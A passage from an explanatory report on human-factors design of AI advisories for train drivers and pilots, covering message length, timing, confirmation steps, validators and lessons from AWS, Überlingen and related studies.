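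An AI advisory about a real fault would probably count as necessary under the rule. The current text, in eCFR's *Flight crewmember duties* (1981), also restricts personal wireless devices and laptops but allows uses directly related to operating the aircraft. The rule would therefore prohibit casual chat with an assistant during an approach, but it would not settle whether a pilot should read 40 words about a fuel pump at 500 feet.

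The FAA's *AC 25.1322-1* (2010), guidance on cockpit alerts for designers of large aircraft, recommends suppressing an alert if the crew could create a hazard by responding to it or being distracted by it. It also advises designers to show by analysis and tests that delaying or suppressing alerts does not harm safety.

Take-off is the clearest case for holding alerts back. At high speed, an aircraft may no longer have enough runway to stop, so abandoning the take-off over a minor fault can cause an accident. A pilots' forum thread, *inhibits on takeoff roll Boeing 737 NG*, quotes a Boeing manual on alerts for wind shear (a sudden change in wind) detected ahead of the aircraft. The system suppresses new cautions between 80 knots and a height of 400 feet, and new warnings, which are more serious, between 100 knots and 50 feet. A forum post is a weak source for the exact limits, but it is sensible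 to suppress the more serious alerts for less of the take-off.

Suppressing alerts can also be dangerous, particularly when pilots do it by hand. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* reports that pilots sometimes switch off terrain alerts because they find them a nuisance, which can lead to crashes into the ground. When suppression ends automatically at 400 feet, nobody has to remember to switch the alerts back on. An assistant that a train driver can mute should likewise unmute itself or show clearly that it is muted.

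### When the operator most needs advice

Advice is often most valuable when the operator is least able to absorb it. A serious fault leaves less time to act and gives the operator more to do, so reading and deciding take longer. An assistant that waits for the workload to fall may give its advice too late, but advising immediately may distract the operator from the controls when they need attention.

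When possible, an advisory should appear before the difficult moment. The pilots at Telluride could have learned the correct flap setting while the aircraft was standing on the runway. The only sign of the failing engine, however, appeared during take-off. For a problem like that, the operator needs to have learned the response already, and the advisory should be at most a brief cue to start it.

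Sometimes the operator can create more time by pulling over or, at a safe height, delaying an approach. The first message could then give only that action, with the explanation to follow. This does not work for a train near a neutral section.

The remaining option there is to shorten the advisory. At the pace assumed above, a driver reads six words in under four seconds, which cuts the total from 41 seconds to about 21. Such a short instruction gives no reasons, so the driver can check it less thoroughly. If the assistant is not accurate enough to justify acting on six unexplained words, the driver is better off following the standard procedure at that point.

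### Unprompted and requested advice

An operator who asks for advice can choose a quiet moment and is ready for the answer. They don't have to notice an unexpected message, and false alerts are not a problem. But asking takes time, and operators can ask only about problems they know they have, so nobody at Telluride could have asked about the failing engine.

Unprompted advice such as LISA's makes most sense when the operator may not have noticed something and still has time to act on it. A driver who is already looking at a fault code gains less from an assistant that interrupts to explain it. Unprompted advice also requires access to the vehicle's instruments and a low rate of false alarms.

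As a compromise, the assistant can signal that it has advice and let the operator decide when to receive it. Researchers call this a negotiated interruption. In a driving-simulator study at the University of Toronto, Lottridge interrupted drivers with ringing or beeping and arithmetic questions. Drivers handled the interruptions better when they could negotiate them. This result does not show that they drove more safely, and the effects on driving differed with personal traits such as working memory.

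In the neutral-section example, the driver could not leave such an offer unopened for long. The driver would not know the time limit unless the display showed it, and a countdown would draw more glances. A simpler design would make the offer only when the driver has minutes to spare and give a short warning otherwise.

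## How long an advisory should be and what form it should take

At the reading pace assumed for the neutral section, a driver takes 0.6 seconds to read each word of an advisory, and a train at 300 km/h covers 50 metres in that time. A word is worth that time if it changes what the driver does or helps the driver notice that the advice is wrong, but many words in fluent paragraphs do neither.

### Rewriting the 40-word fault message

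The invented advisory about traction converter 2 has four parts of ten words each. The table puts the action first and cuts each part to five words.

| Part | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Continue on the remaining converter. Keep traction demand below 70% | Continue with traction below 70%. |
| Reason | Traction converter 2 has shut down after a cooling fault | Converter 2 off: cooling fault. |
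| Limit | do not reset the converter while the train is moving | Do not reset while moving. |
| Later task | and tell the control centre before the next station stop | Tell control before next stop. |

The first three lines, 15 words in all, appear at once, and the fourth appears when the driver has dealt with the fault. Each line fits into one two-second glance, including half a second to refocus, so the driver never has to find their place mid-sentence. Reading the first three lines takes six seconds with eyes off the track, compared with 16 for the paragraph.

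Leaving out the call to the control centre would have been unsafe, because the controller has to know that a train is short of power. Sending the call later avoids this problem, but the driver then depends on the assistant to send it in time.

The smaller cuts carry some risk too. The driver cannot tell from "Off" whether the converter tripped or someone switched it off. The limit no longer names the converter, so the driver has to read the line above to understand it. A driver who skips the limit's first two words still reads "reset while moving", the same dangerous misreading. "Reset only when stopped" would avoid that and save another word, but it implies that the driver may reset the converter at a station, which was not in the original. An engineer who knows the train has to decide whether that is true.

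### What drivers take in from short messages

Even a short message can take more than one glance to read. In *Factors influencing drivers' reading and comprehension of on-board traffic messages* (Cristea and Delhomme, 2015), 49 drivers using a desktop simulator needed about four seconds to read and understand each traffic message. They were faster when a pictogram stood above the text instead of below it, and slower with warnings than with recommendations. However, Inoshita (2026), in *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion*, cites earlier work by Cristea and Delhomme for the opposite result on warnings, so it is unclear whether urgent messages are quicker to read.

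Kantowitz, Hanowski and Garness (1999), in *Development of Human Factors Guidelines for Advanced Traveler Information Systems*, tested the effect of a few extra words. Eighteen people, half aged 18 to 22 and half 65 to 80, steered a simulated car while the computer controlled its speed. A recorded voice told them when to look at a screen, which showed a symbol or some text for eight seconds. Each of the 20 texts had a short version, averaging 2.5 words, and a long one, averaging 5.3. One pair was "School crossing" and "School crossing ahead, children present between 8 AM - 4 PM".

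Drivers answered 95.7% of questions correctly after the short texts and 95.8% after the long ones. The extra words did not measurably reduce accuracy, but the test was easy. Eight seconds is plenty of time to read five words, and each question had only two possible answers, so a driver who understood nothing would still be right half the time by guessing.

The test also does little to show whether the extra words helped. For the school crossing, the question was which type of crossing lay ahead, and both versions contained the answer. A driver could ignore the hours when children were present and still answer correctly.

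The delay before the question affected drivers' recall more than the length of the message did. Drivers answered 94.6% of questions correctly when asked immediately and 90.1% when asked 50 seconds later. Allowing for lucky guesses, they knew the answer about 89% and 80% of the time. The drop was mainly among older drivers. This supports sending the reminder about the control centre near the time of the call, so that the driver doesn't have to remember it for several minutes.

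### Text, speech, tones and symbols

In the same researchers' second experiment, 12 younger and six older drivers tried to learn a set of tones that each stood for a message. All the younger drivers learned them almost perfectly, and then understood and remembered them about as well as spoken messages. None of the older drivers could learn the set, even after considerable practice. Most working drivers are younger than 65, so the result doesn't rule out tones in a cab. But a driver may hear the tone for a rare fault only once in several years, which makes its meaning hard to remember.

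The third experiment tested screen messages, sounds and both together with 36 drivers aged 18 to 30. The drivers understood and remembered more than 96% of the messages, and using both forms was no better than using one. Scores that high left almost no room for improvement, so using both might still help with longer advice about a fault.

Kantowitz and colleagues found no sign that the messages made these people drive worse. Speed and lane position varied less while a message was on the screen. The researchers suggest that processing a message suppresses a driver's control actions. The steadier driving is not entirely reassuring, because a driver who makes fewer corrections may be paying less attention to the road.

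| Form | Main advantage | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The driver can reread it, which matters for numbers | It needs the eyes |
| Speech | The eyes can stay on the track | It passes at its own pace and can mask a radio call |
| Tone | It alerts the driver in a fraction of a second | It carries one learned meaning at most |
| Symbol | The driver can recognise a familiar one at a glance | An unfamiliar one causes errors |
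| Speech with text | The driver can listen first and check a number later | It occupies the ears and attracts the eyes |

In the first experiment, drivers answered 95.6% of questions correctly for the symbols that earlier studies had found easiest to understand, but only 87.5% for the hardest, even though they had learned the symbols beforehand.

The 40-word advisory takes 16 seconds to speak at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute. The driver can't skip the part they already know or slow the speech down at "70%". If they miss the number, they have to ask for a repeat and wait again. A controller may also call during those 16 seconds, because a train that loses power tends to run late, and controllers tend to call late trains. An assistant could stay silent while the radio is in use, but only if it can detect that.

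For the converter fault, a reasonable compromise is to speak only the action, which takes two seconds, and leave all three lines on the screen. The driver immediately hears what to do and can read the reason at a quiet moment. Nobody appears to have tested this suggestion in a cab.

### Brevity against checking

The action line alone is the shortest useful advisory, but it gives the driver almost nothing to check. The driver can check a reason line against the train's own display. If it reads "Converter 2 off" and the display shows that converter 1 has shut down, the driver knows that something is wrong. A general remark, such as that overheating often shuts converters down, takes longer to read and doesn't help the driver spot a mistake, because it fits correct and incorrect advice equally well.

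The earlier rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile also applies to extra words. Suppose again that wrong advice costs an hour's delay, and that 1% of advice is wrong. A reason of n words takes 0.6 × n seconds to read, so it saves time on average only if

0.01 × increase in the chance of catching an error × 3,600 > 0.6 × n

A five-word reason takes three seconds and, to be worth including, has to raise the driver's chance of catching an error by more than 8 percentage points. A 25-word explanation takes 15 seconds and has to raise it by 42 points, which is a large gain to expect from an explanation. The calculation counts only delay, so the risk of a collision could justify more words.

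A statement of uncertainty can take much less time to read than a reason. "No manual found" takes 1.8 seconds to read and marks the answers most worth checking. The name of a manual is less useful while driving because the driver can't open it, though it would help a mechanic or a driver who has stopped.

### Whether explanations and stated confidence help

These calculations assume that people use a reason to test advice, but they may instead take it as a sign that the advice is good. The evidence is mixed and comes from people at desks, not operators. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of an LLM chat with a dashboard for industrial tasks, cites earlier studies that linked over-reliance with harder tasks and with more elaborate explanations. In the hotel-review experiment described earlier, people with ChatGPT's explanations were the most accurate overall, but a time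 limit hurt them most.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people who received advice from an AI. Some also got an explanation of its uncertainty, some got an explanation of its verdict, and some got neither. The explanations did not significantly change people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI.

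People were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 5.9 when its certainty was high and 5.6 when it was low. Whether the advice was correct made less difference, with averages of 5.8 for correct advice and 5.7 for incorrect advice. Both differences are small, and these ratings don't show whether people followed wrong advice.

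A driver can reasonably be swayed by an assistant's stated certainty if that certainty is accurate. But a model that often guesses when it lacks the information to answer can attach high certainty to a guess. Before an assistant displays "90% sure", its developers should test it on the kinds of faults the driver will meet and check that about 90% of the answers with that label are right.

In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to follow its advice, with a correlation of 0.425. They were also somewhat more likely to use its explanations, while people who trusted it less turned to the underlying evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". These are correlations, and reading an explanation may have raised trust. But if the pattern holds in a cab, explanations would mostly be used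 by drivers who were going to follow the advice anyway.

People rely on the AI most when they are unsure of their own answer. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people rated their confidence in their first answer from 1 to 5, then saw the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when their confidence was 1 and 35.9% when it was 5. The analysis was post hoc, and deferring when unsure makes sense if the AI is usually right. But it also means that a driver facing an unfamiliar fault is the most likely to accept a wrong answer. If the advisory includes a fact that the driver can compare with an instrument, the driver has a way to check it even without knowing the equipment well.

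### AdaptiveCoPilot and eight pilots

An assistant might adjust the length and form of its advisories to how busy the operator is. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *AdaptiveCoPilot* with pilots doing preflight checks in a virtual-reality model of a Black Hawk helicopter. A forehead sensor used near-infrared light to measure blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Software used the readings to class the pilot's working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, optimal or overloaded.

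Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, then selected the guidance. Overloaded pilots got only the essential information, mainly through visual cues such as a ghostly hand pointing at the right switch, while underloaded pilots got more detail in more forms. Guidance appeared after the pilot had gone ten seconds without a new correct action.

Eight licensed pilots, only one of them a Black Hawk pilot, did nine procedures in each of three ways: with the checklist and error alerts alone, with guidance in a randomly chosen form, and with adaptive guidance.

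| Measure | Adaptive guidance compared with checklist alone | Adaptive compared with random guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory in the optimal state | More often | More often |
| Attention in the optimal state | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Perception in the optimal state | More often | Less often |
| Errors | About 55% more | No significant difference |
| Time to finish | No significant difference | No significant difference |

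The paper's abstract reports reduced completion times, but the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.30 compared with the checklist). The abstract does not mention the increase in errors, which was significant (p = 0.023).

Wen and colleagues suggest that pilots became complacent because the guidance made the task comfortable. The guidance may also have interrupted them. Random guidance produced about as many errors as adaptive guidance, so the problem is probably the guidance itself rather than how the system adapted it. The study had eight pilots, too few to settle this, and the sensor data from two of them were partly unusable. The researchers also noticed that Phi-3 kept confusing attention with perception.

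The trial is still a reason not to judge an advisory by workload alone, because pilots made more mistakes even though their working memory was in the "optimal" state more often.

The rule for overload would also need changing for a moving vehicle. Visual cues are reasonable in a parked helicopter, where the pilot has nothing else to watch, but an overloaded train driver needs to watch the line. The two experienced Black Hawk pilots the team interviewed thought the system suited training but would be unnecessary in routine operations.

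### Scoring messages without drivers

Testing every wording on people is slow, so developers would like a score a computer can calculate. Inoshita proposes one for messages to drivers who are tired, angry or distracted. Cameras and software classify the driver's emotion and behaviour, the traffic and the car's manoeuvre, and a language model writes a message to match. The score is the average of five marks, each from 0 to 1.

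| Mark | How the method calculates it |
|---|---|
| Conciseness | Full marks up to 8 words, falling steadily to zero at 15 |
| Cognitive load | Loses a third for each numeral, name or pointing word |
| Tone | Compares the message's urgency, as judged by GPT-5, with the calculated risk |
| Context | GPT-5 rates how well the message suits the situation |
| Acceptability | 40% from rules that penalise commands and reward suggestions, 60% from GPT-5 |

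Inoshita compared five language models with a system that picked at random from three fixed templates for each level of risk. The table shows the templates and three of the models.

| Source of the messages | Overall score | Context |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.795 | 0.669 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.790 | 0.673 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.774 | 0.730 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.653 | 0.516 |

The templates ranked first, which Inoshita attributes to their brevity. Inoshita also argues that language models are indispensable for messages that suit the context. The context scores only partly support this claim, because three of the five models scored lower than the templates and Gemma scored just 0.004 higher.

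A more basic problem is that the method gives high scores to short, simple sentences even when they are irrelevant. As a check, Inoshita scored sentences that had nothing to do with the situation, and they averaged 0.677, more than GPT-5-mini's real messages. GPT-5-mini lost most of its marks for writing 12 to 14 words, although its instructions allowed up to 15. Under the formula, a 12-word message gets 0.43 for conciseness and a 14-word one 0.14. The research Inoshita cites favours short messages, but the limits of 8 and 15 words are design choices.

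Fault advice would do badly on these rules. Shown as one message, the rewritten advisory scores zero for conciseness. Its two numerals cap its load score at a third of the marks, and its two commands reduce the rule-based part of its acceptability score to zero. This is slightly unfair, since the method was meant for suggestions such as taking a rest. Dropping "70%" would improve the score but make the advice useless.

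The rules for acceptability can score a polite message above a safer one. They give "Do not reset while moving" 0.2 and "Perhaps consider resetting the converter", which could be dangerous advice on a moving train, 0.7. Both messages have five words and no numerals, so they get the same marks for conciseness and load. None of the five marks directly measures whether a message is true. GPT-5 might give the second message a lower mark for context, but only if it had information about the correct procedure.

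Inoshita checked GPT-5's ratings against those of two other models, and the three ranked messages fairly consistently. This shows that the models share a standard, but drivers may have a different one, and they may still misread a message they like or follow it too readily. Inoshita acknowledges that no driver took part and names simulator studies with people as the highest priority. The score could help developers discard messages that are obviously too long before a trial with drivers, but only the trial can show how long people look down, what they understand and what they do.

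### Writing messages or choosing approved ones

A language model can interpret the fault and choose from a library of messages that engineers and drivers have already approved, rather than write the driver's message itself. Collision-avoidance equipment in aircraft similarly uses a few fixed commands. Inoshita describes a related system, ConnectGPT, which interprets traffic situations and converts them into standard messages for connected vehicles.

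If the model picks from a library of prewritten messages, it can't invent a procedure. Someone has checked each sentence for accuracy, length and ambiguity, and drivers can learn the messages in training. After seeing a message a few times, they know where on the line to find the number. The model can still choose the wrong message, and a polished message for the wrong fault may be harder to doubt than a clumsy one. If the model also fills in values such as "70%", software has to check them against the manual or the train's data.

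A library that builds messages from parts can produce unsafe combinations even when engineers have approved every part. If they approve 50 actions, 50 reasons and 20 limits, they have checked 120 lines, but the model can combine these into 50,000 messages. One message might tell a driver to continue and give smoke in the converter as the reason. Approving whole messages, or listing which parts may go together, would prevent this.

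Freely generated messages are more flexible than fixed ones because they can deal with two faults at once, answer an unforeseen follow-up question and respond to what the driver is doing. *Driver Assistant* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two types in a simulated car that drove itself but could prompt the driver to take over. One system used GPT-4 to write advice suited to the road and the driver's behaviour. The other spoke four fixed messages, such as "Construction zone approaching". The researchers counted how often 36 drivers turned to another activity, such as reading a phone, in each five-minute section.

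| Risk on the road | Other tasks, fixed messages | Other tasks, GPT-4 advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.31 | 4.51 |
| Low | 5.46 | 3.66 |
| Medium | 5.20 | 3.80 |
| High | 1.66 | 3.11 |

Drivers did fewer other tasks in total with GPT-4 than with fixed messages, but nearly twice as many in the highest-risk section. Xiang and colleagues present this more even pattern as a benefit, but that section is where drivers have most reason to stop reading their phones. The wording may not explain either result, because the GPT-4 system also tracked the driver's eyes and displayed a cartoon face and coloured warnings, while the fixed messages came on regardless of what the driver was doing. The team interviewed 20 drivers before designing the system, and the preferences they reported included simple, crisp advice, which fixed messages can also provide.

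No experiment appears to have compared a library of approved messages with freely generated text for faults in a working cab. Until one does, it is probably safer to use approved messages while the vehicle is moving and allow generated answers once it has stopped, when the driver has time to read and check them. If no approved message fits, the assistant should show that none does and direct the driver to the standard procedure, because a model that has to choose a message will pick the nearest match, which may be wrong.

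## Confirmation steps and independent checks

To reduce over-reliance, a designer can require the operator to confirm an advisory before acting on it. Whether this helps depends on what confirming involves. An operator can press "OK" without knowing anything about the fault, but needs some knowledge of it to compare the advice with an instrument.

### Four steps that people call confirmation

Suppose traction converter 1 has shut down, but the assistant tells the driver to isolate (disconnect) converter 2. The table shows four ways the driver might confirm the message.

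| Step | What the driver does | Error it can catch | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledging | Presses a button to show that the message arrived | A message that nobody noticed | The wrong advice stands |
| Repeating | Says "isolate converter 2" | A misheard or misread message | The driver repeats the mistake accurately |
| Checking | Compares the message with the train's fault display | Wrong advice | The driver sees that converter 1 is the one that is off |
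| Authorising | Answers "yes" to "Isolate converter 2?" | A slip, such as touching the wrong button | The driver disconnects a working converter |

If the assistant retrieves the procedure for the wrong fault, only a check against the display catches the mistake, because the display can be right when the assistant is wrong. A second language model that reads the same manual may make the same error. Opening the manual at the page the assistant cited would expose a misquotation, but it would not show that the procedure was for the wrong fault. Even the display check fails if the display and the assistant depend on the same broken sensor.

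Checking is the slowest step in handling an alarm. *Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems* (Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud, 2021), a report for Canada's transport ministry, reproduces estimates that operators take 1 to 7 seconds to accept an alarm and 6 to 30 seconds to investigate it. A driver given one second to confirm an alarm will therefore only acknowledge it, without time to check it.

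### How cancelling a warning becomes automatic

Britain's railways have long required drivers to acknowledge warnings through the Automatic Warning System (AWS). As a train approaches a green signal, equipment in the cab sounds a bell. If the signal is yellow or red, it sounds a horn, and the train brakes automatically unless the driver presses a button within about 2.5 seconds. A yellow and black disc, known as the sunflower, then reminds the driver of the warning. A driver who presses the button without thinking therefore loses the protection of automatic braking.

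For *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 drivers, and 155 of them (56%) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once. Most of these said they had done so between one and six times, and very few said it happened every day. The researchers also had a small set of data from train recorders. On seven of the 11 occasions when the horn sounded, the driver was already pressing the button, and on the other four the driver took 0.6 seconds on average to press it.

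The recorder data cover one driver on one day, so the seven out of 11 is weak evidence about drivers in general. A fast press doesn't prove inattention, because the driver can see the magnet that triggers the warning and may have read the signal well before reaching it, but it doesn't show that they read the signal either. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues cite research in which more experienced drivers took considerably longer to respond, perhaps because they looked at the signal first.

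The design encourages the habit because drivers hear the same horn whether the next signal is red or nothing needs doing. Railways extended AWS from signals to speed restrictions and some level crossings, using the same horn for all of them. More than three-quarters of the drivers whom McLeod and colleagues surveyed had met a warning they did not expect. Drivers accelerated after five of the 11 recorded warnings, which the researchers consider mostly legitimate. Queensland's version also gives no stronger alert for a red signal, according to *Automatic warning system alert limitations*, a safety notice from the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator. The notice is marked "Closed – Not addressed".

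AWS still does some good. In an eye-tracking study that Ahmadi Rad and colleagues describe, drivers often first looked at a signal after the warning had sounded.

### Acknowledged warnings before a red signal

On 22 August 2007, a train passed a red signal near Didcot in southern England. RAIB (2008), the British body that investigates rail accidents, thought the most likely explanation was that the driver expected the previous signal to clear, lost focus, and cancelled two AWS warnings in quick succession without checking what the signal showed.

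Britain has a second system, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), that does not depend on the driver's response. It brakes a train that passes a fitted signal at red or approaches it too fast, according to RAIB's report on a steam-hauled train that passed a red signal in March 2015. The driver of that train had acknowledged the warning for the preceding caution signal but did not slow down enough. TPWS should then have stopped the train, but RAIB found that the crew had earlier cancelled an AWS brake application in a way that also disabled later ones, including those from TPWS. The crew had treated the earlier brake application as a nuisance to clear, although the rules required them to stop and call the signaller.

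The collision near Elstow, Bedfordshire, on 19 June 2026 killed a driver and injured more than 160 people. *RAIB says East Midlands train hit 76mph after Bedford Train Crash warning* (Turner, 2026) reports that the train in front had stopped after a false AWS warning at a green signal. The second train passed a red signal at about 58 mph while accelerating, and its driver first braked about ten seconds before the collision, at about 76 mph (Black Cat Radio, *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow*). Turner also reports that this driver had acknowledged a warning, but RAIB is still investigating and has not yet established why the train passed the signal, so it is too early to call this a case of automatic cancelling. The drivers' union Aslef blamed the lack of TPWS on that stretch of line (Morning Star, *Driver past red signal at 76mph moments before hitting back of train*).

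Accident reports cannot show how often drivers cancel a warning and then forget it, because nobody investigates the warnings that drivers act on. But McLeod and colleagues report that failing to respond to a caution signal was the most common cause of passing a red signal in British incident data from 1996 to 2002.

Ahmadi Rad and colleagues conclude that a train should brake when the situation becomes unsafe, regardless of what the driver has acknowledged. Similarly, dismissing an AI assistant's message should never switch off another safeguard.

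One proposal would make the driver's response depend on the signal. The driver would press "clear" or "caution" to report what the signal showed, so they would have to look at it first. This would turn an acknowledgement into a check, although during a run of yellow signals, pressing "caution" could become as automatic as pressing the present button.

### Readback and text clearances

Pilots repeat a controller's instructions, such as a clearance to a new altitude, and the controller listens for mistakes. Kim Cardosi's *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (1993) examined 48 hours of recordings from eight American control centres, containing about 5,000 transmissions from controllers. Fewer than 1% of these transmissions led to a communication error, and errors were more common in messages that contained more pieces of information.

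Readback also depends on the listener noticing mistakes. If pilots repeat one clearance in 100 wrongly and controllers notice four of every five mistakes, one clearance in 500 still has an uncorrected mistake. Readback also takes time. Cardosi and Boole (1991) found that urgent calls to avoid other traffic took about 11 seconds on average, from the start of the call to the end of the pilot's correct reply.

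Controllers can also send clearances as text. The pilot reads the message and selects a standard reply, such as "WILCO" (will comply) or "UNABLE", and does not normally repeat the content. Nobody can mishear text, and the crew can reread it, but "WILCO" does not show that they read the number correctly, which makes it closer to the AWS button than to a readback. Text is also slower. Karol Kerns's 1991 review of simulator studies found that exchanges took about twice as long as by voice. Under one international standard for ocean flights, 95% of pilots' replies should come within 60 seconds. That is reasonable for a change of height in mid-Atlantic, but 60 seconds would use up the whole approach to the neutral section in the earlier example.

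A driver could read an advisory back to an AI assistant, and software could compare the words with the original. This would catch the dangerous misreading of "do not reset the converter" as "reset the converter". Repeating 15 words takes about six seconds at an ordinary speaking pace, so it would be better to repeat only the most important part ("no reset"), which takes about one second.

Software that only compares the driver's readback with the original message would not catch a hallucination, because the driver would be repeating it correctly. A human controller, by contrast, may realise on hearing a clearance read back that it was the wrong one to give.

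### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a problem before they can accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people who were choosing an ingredient to replace in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. Some had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion at once with an explanation. They also liked the designs less, and gave the worst ratings to the ones that reduced over-reliance most.

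*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato and colleagues, 2022) tested the decide-first version with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the advice less useful, but did not take longer over the task.

Asking operators to decide before they see an advisory can reduce their reliance on good advice as well as bad. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 advisories are wrong, and that deciding first cuts the share of wrong advisories operators follow from 60% to 45% and the share of correct ones from 95% to 92%. They then follow 7.5 fewer wrong advisories but also 28.5 fewer correct ones. On these invented figures, the step is worthwhile only if following a wrong advisory does more than 3.8 times as much harm as not following a correct one. That is plausible for shutting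 down an engine, but not for a suggestion about when to coast.

Neither experiment involved a moving vehicle or a deadline. A driver with a 19-second margin cannot wait 30 seconds. Deciding before seeing the assistant's answer might work, because the assistant takes several seconds to generate it and the driver could think about the fault in that time. Typing or speaking the decision would still take attention away from watching the line.

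The step also works badly when the operator and the assistant share the same wrong belief. The pilots at Telluride who asked about flaps would probably have chosen the usual setting for a training aircraft, and the assistant would then have confirmed it. Deciding first helps an operator who knows something the assistant has got wrong, but it helps much less when the operator faces an unfamiliar fault.

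### Checks that take none of the operator's time

Software can check an advisory before the operator sees it. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, describe this for process plants. In their design, the language model plans a recovery from a fault but cannot operate anything itself:

1. Software detects the fault and fetches the relevant facts about the plant.
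2. The model proposes an action in a fixed format that names the equipment and settings.
3. A separate program, the validator, accepts the action or rejects it with a reason.
4. After a rejection, the model tries again with that reason in its prompt. When it has used up its allowed attempts, a fallback that engineers prepared in advance takes over.

The validator can work in two ways. A rule-based validator compares the proposal with a description of the plant and rejects any proposal that names a valve that doesn't exist, calls for an operating state the plant can't reach from its present one, or gives pump settings that don't fit that state. This takes almost no time, but it doesn't account for how temperatures and flows will change.

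A simulation-based validator copies the plant's current state into a computer model and tests the action there. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a reactor with fouled cooling surfaces. The cooling valve is already fully open, so the plant may be unable to reach a lower target temperature even if that target is permitted. The simulation would reject it. The reactor instead needs less material flowing in, which reduces the heat it produces.

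Their system would apply an accepted action directly to the plant. A cab assistant could use the same filter to check the model's advice before displaying it. One rule could block any advice to reset a converter while the train is moving, and another could reject a traction limit outside the permitted range. The software would need the advice as a structured action, because it can't reliably apply such rules to free text.

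| Mistake in the advice | Rule-based check | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Names equipment that does not exist | Catches it | Catches it |
| Sets a target that the equipment cannot reach | Misses it | Catches it |
| Gives a permitted procedure for the wrong fault | Usually misses it | Misses it if the simulation assumes the same fault |
| Leaves out a step that matters an hour later | Misses it unless a rule requires the step | Misses it if the simulation stops sooner |

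The third mistake is the most worrying. In one of Vyas and colleagues' test plants, liquid has to go through a bypass pump if the main pump fails, but can still take the main route if a sensor is faulty. If the assistant mistakes the sensor fault for a pump failure, it will propose the bypass. The bypass works, so a check of the rules alone would probably accept the proposal, although the plant didn't need the change.

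Someone also has to write the validator's rules. A rule on flap settings for a hot, high airport would have blocked the wrong answer at Telluride, but software with that rule could have given the pilot the right setting without a language model. Vyas and colleagues advise against their own approach where a set of rules already solves the problem. A validator is most useful where engineers can list what is forbidden but not every good response.

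The paper gives no performance figures, so it does not show how many bad proposals a validator stops. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 advisories are wrong and the validator blocks 80% of them, along with 2% of the correct ones. It removes 40 wrong advisories and 19 good ones. Of the 941 that the operator sees, ten are wrong, or 1.1% instead of 5%. These ten have passed every rule, so they will look reasonable. They are also rare enough for an operator to become complacent about them.

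A validator doesn't need the operator's attention, but it does use some of the available time. In the neutral-section example, the assistant had 14 seconds to produce an answer. If each attempt takes five seconds and the rule check is instant, there is time for two attempts. If a simulation adds three seconds to each, there is time for only one, and the driver gets the fallback if that attempt is rejected. Vyas and colleagues think cloud-based models suit plant decisions that can wait for tens of seconds, but many decisions in a cab have to be made sooner.

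### Überlingen and the rule on which source to obey

A check can leave the operator with two sources that disagree. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing courses at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was working alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend.

Both aircraft carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), whose units exchange signals so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. A few seconds after the controller's instruction, TCAS commanded the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's instruction to descend, so both aircraft descended. They collided less than a minute after the controller's first instruction, and all 71 people on board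 died.

The controller did not know about the TCAS commands and repeated the instruction to descend. Readback could not have solved this, since the Tupolev's crew had understood the controller correctly. They also had an independent source in the cockpit, TCAS, which contradicted the instruction, but they had no clear rule on which to obey and only seconds to choose. Germany's accident investigators concluded in 2004 that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

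The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had obeyed TCAS or both had obeyed only the controller. Under TCAS, the Tupolev would have climbed while the 757 descended. Under the controller, the 757 would have stayed level, since it had no instruction to change height, and the Tupolev would have passed below it. The crews therefore needed a shared rule even more than they needed to know which source was more accurate. Pilots now have to follow TCAS even when a controller tells them otherwise. Aviation calls a TCAS instruction a "resolution advisory", but under the definitions used here it is a command.

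British train drivers have a rule for a similar conflict. According to the task analysis that Ahmadi Rad and colleagues reproduce, if the AWS bell sounds when the signal is clearly not green, the driver stops the train and contacts the signaller. The driver doesn't have to work out whether the AWS or the signal is faulty.

An AI advisory needs a fixed place in the operator's order of priority, below signals, train protection, TCAS and the controller. Software should not display an advisory if it can detect a conflict with any of these. Following a fixed order will sometimes mean trusting the wrong source, but an operator with ten seconds left has little chance of judging each case better, and other people can predict what someone who follows the order will do.

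### Which actions deserve a check

A five-second check on each of 1,000 advisories takes 83 minutes in total, during which a train at 300 km/h covers more than 400 km. If only 50 of the advisories recommend something hard to reverse, such as isolating equipment that the crew can't restart on the move, checking just those takes a little over four minutes.

To compare the benefits, suppose that 1% of advice is wrong and the check catches half of the errors. Suppose also that a mistake causes a delay of two minutes if it is easy to reverse and an hour if it is hard to reverse.

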